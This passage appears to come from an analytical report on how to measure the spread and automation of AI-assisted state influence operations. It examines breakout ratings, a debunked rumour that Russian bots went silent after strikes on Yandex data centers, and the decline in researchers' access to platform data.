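Breakout ratings appear to have risen, but this is weak evidence of a trend. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Five of the 24 operations rated in 2025 and 2026 reached Category Four or Five. But even if one operation in five had always reached Category Four or Five, a batch of five would contain none about a third of the time.

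Individual ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because of its apparent media partnerships, and later lowered it to Two. Official denials are somewhat firmer evidence of spread. Johnson reports that in May 2026 Bolivia's government denied a claim, made in a fake audio clip from Dark Clark, that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. The speaker in the clip was supposedly an employee of the state water company. But a nervous government might deny a claim that few people had heard, and a denial doesn't show how many people made the clip.

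### Why volume isn't on the list

The amount of AI-generated content is the easiest indicator to measure but one of the least useful. It measures the content stage, where human labor already matters least, so it would keep rising even if every other stage still needed a full staff. Ordinary people also use AI to write posts, and nobody can reliably separate their text from an operator's.

Operations also produced huge volumes before they had good language models. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that made the announcement news.

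### The Russian bots that supposedly went silent

A sudden fall in activity can mislead people as easily as a rise. Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Less than a day after the last of these attacks, X users were saying that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's far-right AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most shared posts had 6.3 million views in total. According to *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026), Ukraine's president also promoted the theory. Many users said that social media felt more pleasant.

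Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claim in two steps, starting with what the evidence measured. The most cited chart, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, which stops whenever Yandex goes offline. The chart doesn't cover social media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside it but contained no data on the party.

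The second step was to measure the communities named in the posts. Graphika already tracks thousands of political communities, so it could compare them before and after the strikes. It also checked public counts from Reddit. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 accounts in AfD communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent. None of the communities lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces, which the viral posts hadn't mentioned.

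This is strong evidence against a collapse, but it can't rule out a small loss. If 20 of the thousand AfD accounts had been Russian and had posted an average amount, their silence would have cut the total by only 2 percent. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, avoided that problem by tracking known Russian accounts directly, and found that the networks had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

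Even a real collapse in bot activity would have shown that the bots depended on Yandex's servers, but little about how many people ran them. There was also an innocent explanation for any change in tone. Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, points out that many of the people who spread lies and abuse online are not foreign.

The website America 2.0 handled the rumor well by deciding in advance what evidence would change its assessment. Its *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026) rated the claim's credibility as low. The rating would move to "mixed" if independent data showed a fall in posting, to "credible" if researchers tied the fall to the strikes, and to "confirmed" if platforms linked named operations to Yandex. Setting the thresholds for the seven indicators now serves the same purpose.

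### Who can still look

Outsiders used to be able to check such a claim much faster. Twitter gave researchers the data on the six midterm networks on October 26, 2022, and they published their analysis six days later. Platforms often shared such data at the time, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and takedowns between 2019 and 2024. DiResta, who worked there, says the takedown X announced in August 2026 was its first public one in years. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

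The U.S. government has also cut back. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate lapse, and the department shut its successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Techdirt's *How MAGA Killed Foreign Influence Research* (2025) blames a political campaign that treated such work as censorship. DiResta agrees, though she helped run one of the projects accused of it. In October 2025, members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how common bots were, and no U.S. law requires platforms to give researchers data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*.

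Researchers have found partial substitutes. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that his team measured the false stories about President Zelenskyy with commercial tools that count messages without providing most of the text. The counts show how far a story spread, but not who posted it or whether a person was typing. X now displays where accounts are based, and FDD used this to show that several supposed locals were in Hong Kong or had connected through X's Android app for China.

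AI companies' reports are the most important addition, because they reveal work reports, personnel decisions and instruction files that no platform would see. Darren Linvill told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. But each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models, and OpenAI warns that operators may use models from several companies.

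European law gives researchers access to platform data that American law doesn't. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks such as coordinated manipulation every year, and its Article 40 entitles researchers to public data and, under stricter conditions, to internal data. But applications are slow, must concern a specific project and often fail, according to Holnburger (2026), *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis from the German research center CeMAS. The law is therefore little use for checking a rumor within days, but it could help with less urgent questions, such as how long fake accounts survive or how quickly networks rebuild.

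### What nobody can observe

The number of accounts per operator is the earliest indicator, but nobody can currently measure it across a whole operation because AI companies and platforms each see only part of it. They could measure it reliably for a sample of operations by matching their records, and publish only the ratio.

Long private conversations are even harder to observe. On encrypted services such as WhatsApp, the platform can't read the messages, and if the operator runs an open-weight model, no AI company can either. The people being persuaded have the messages but don't know they are evidence. No one has yet measured how well believable accounts survive, though the figures could come from platforms or test purchases.

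That leaves headcounts, which become public late, through leaks or in court. With delays like those for the IRA and GoLaxy, the public might not learn until 2030 or later about an operation that stopped needing staff in 2028.
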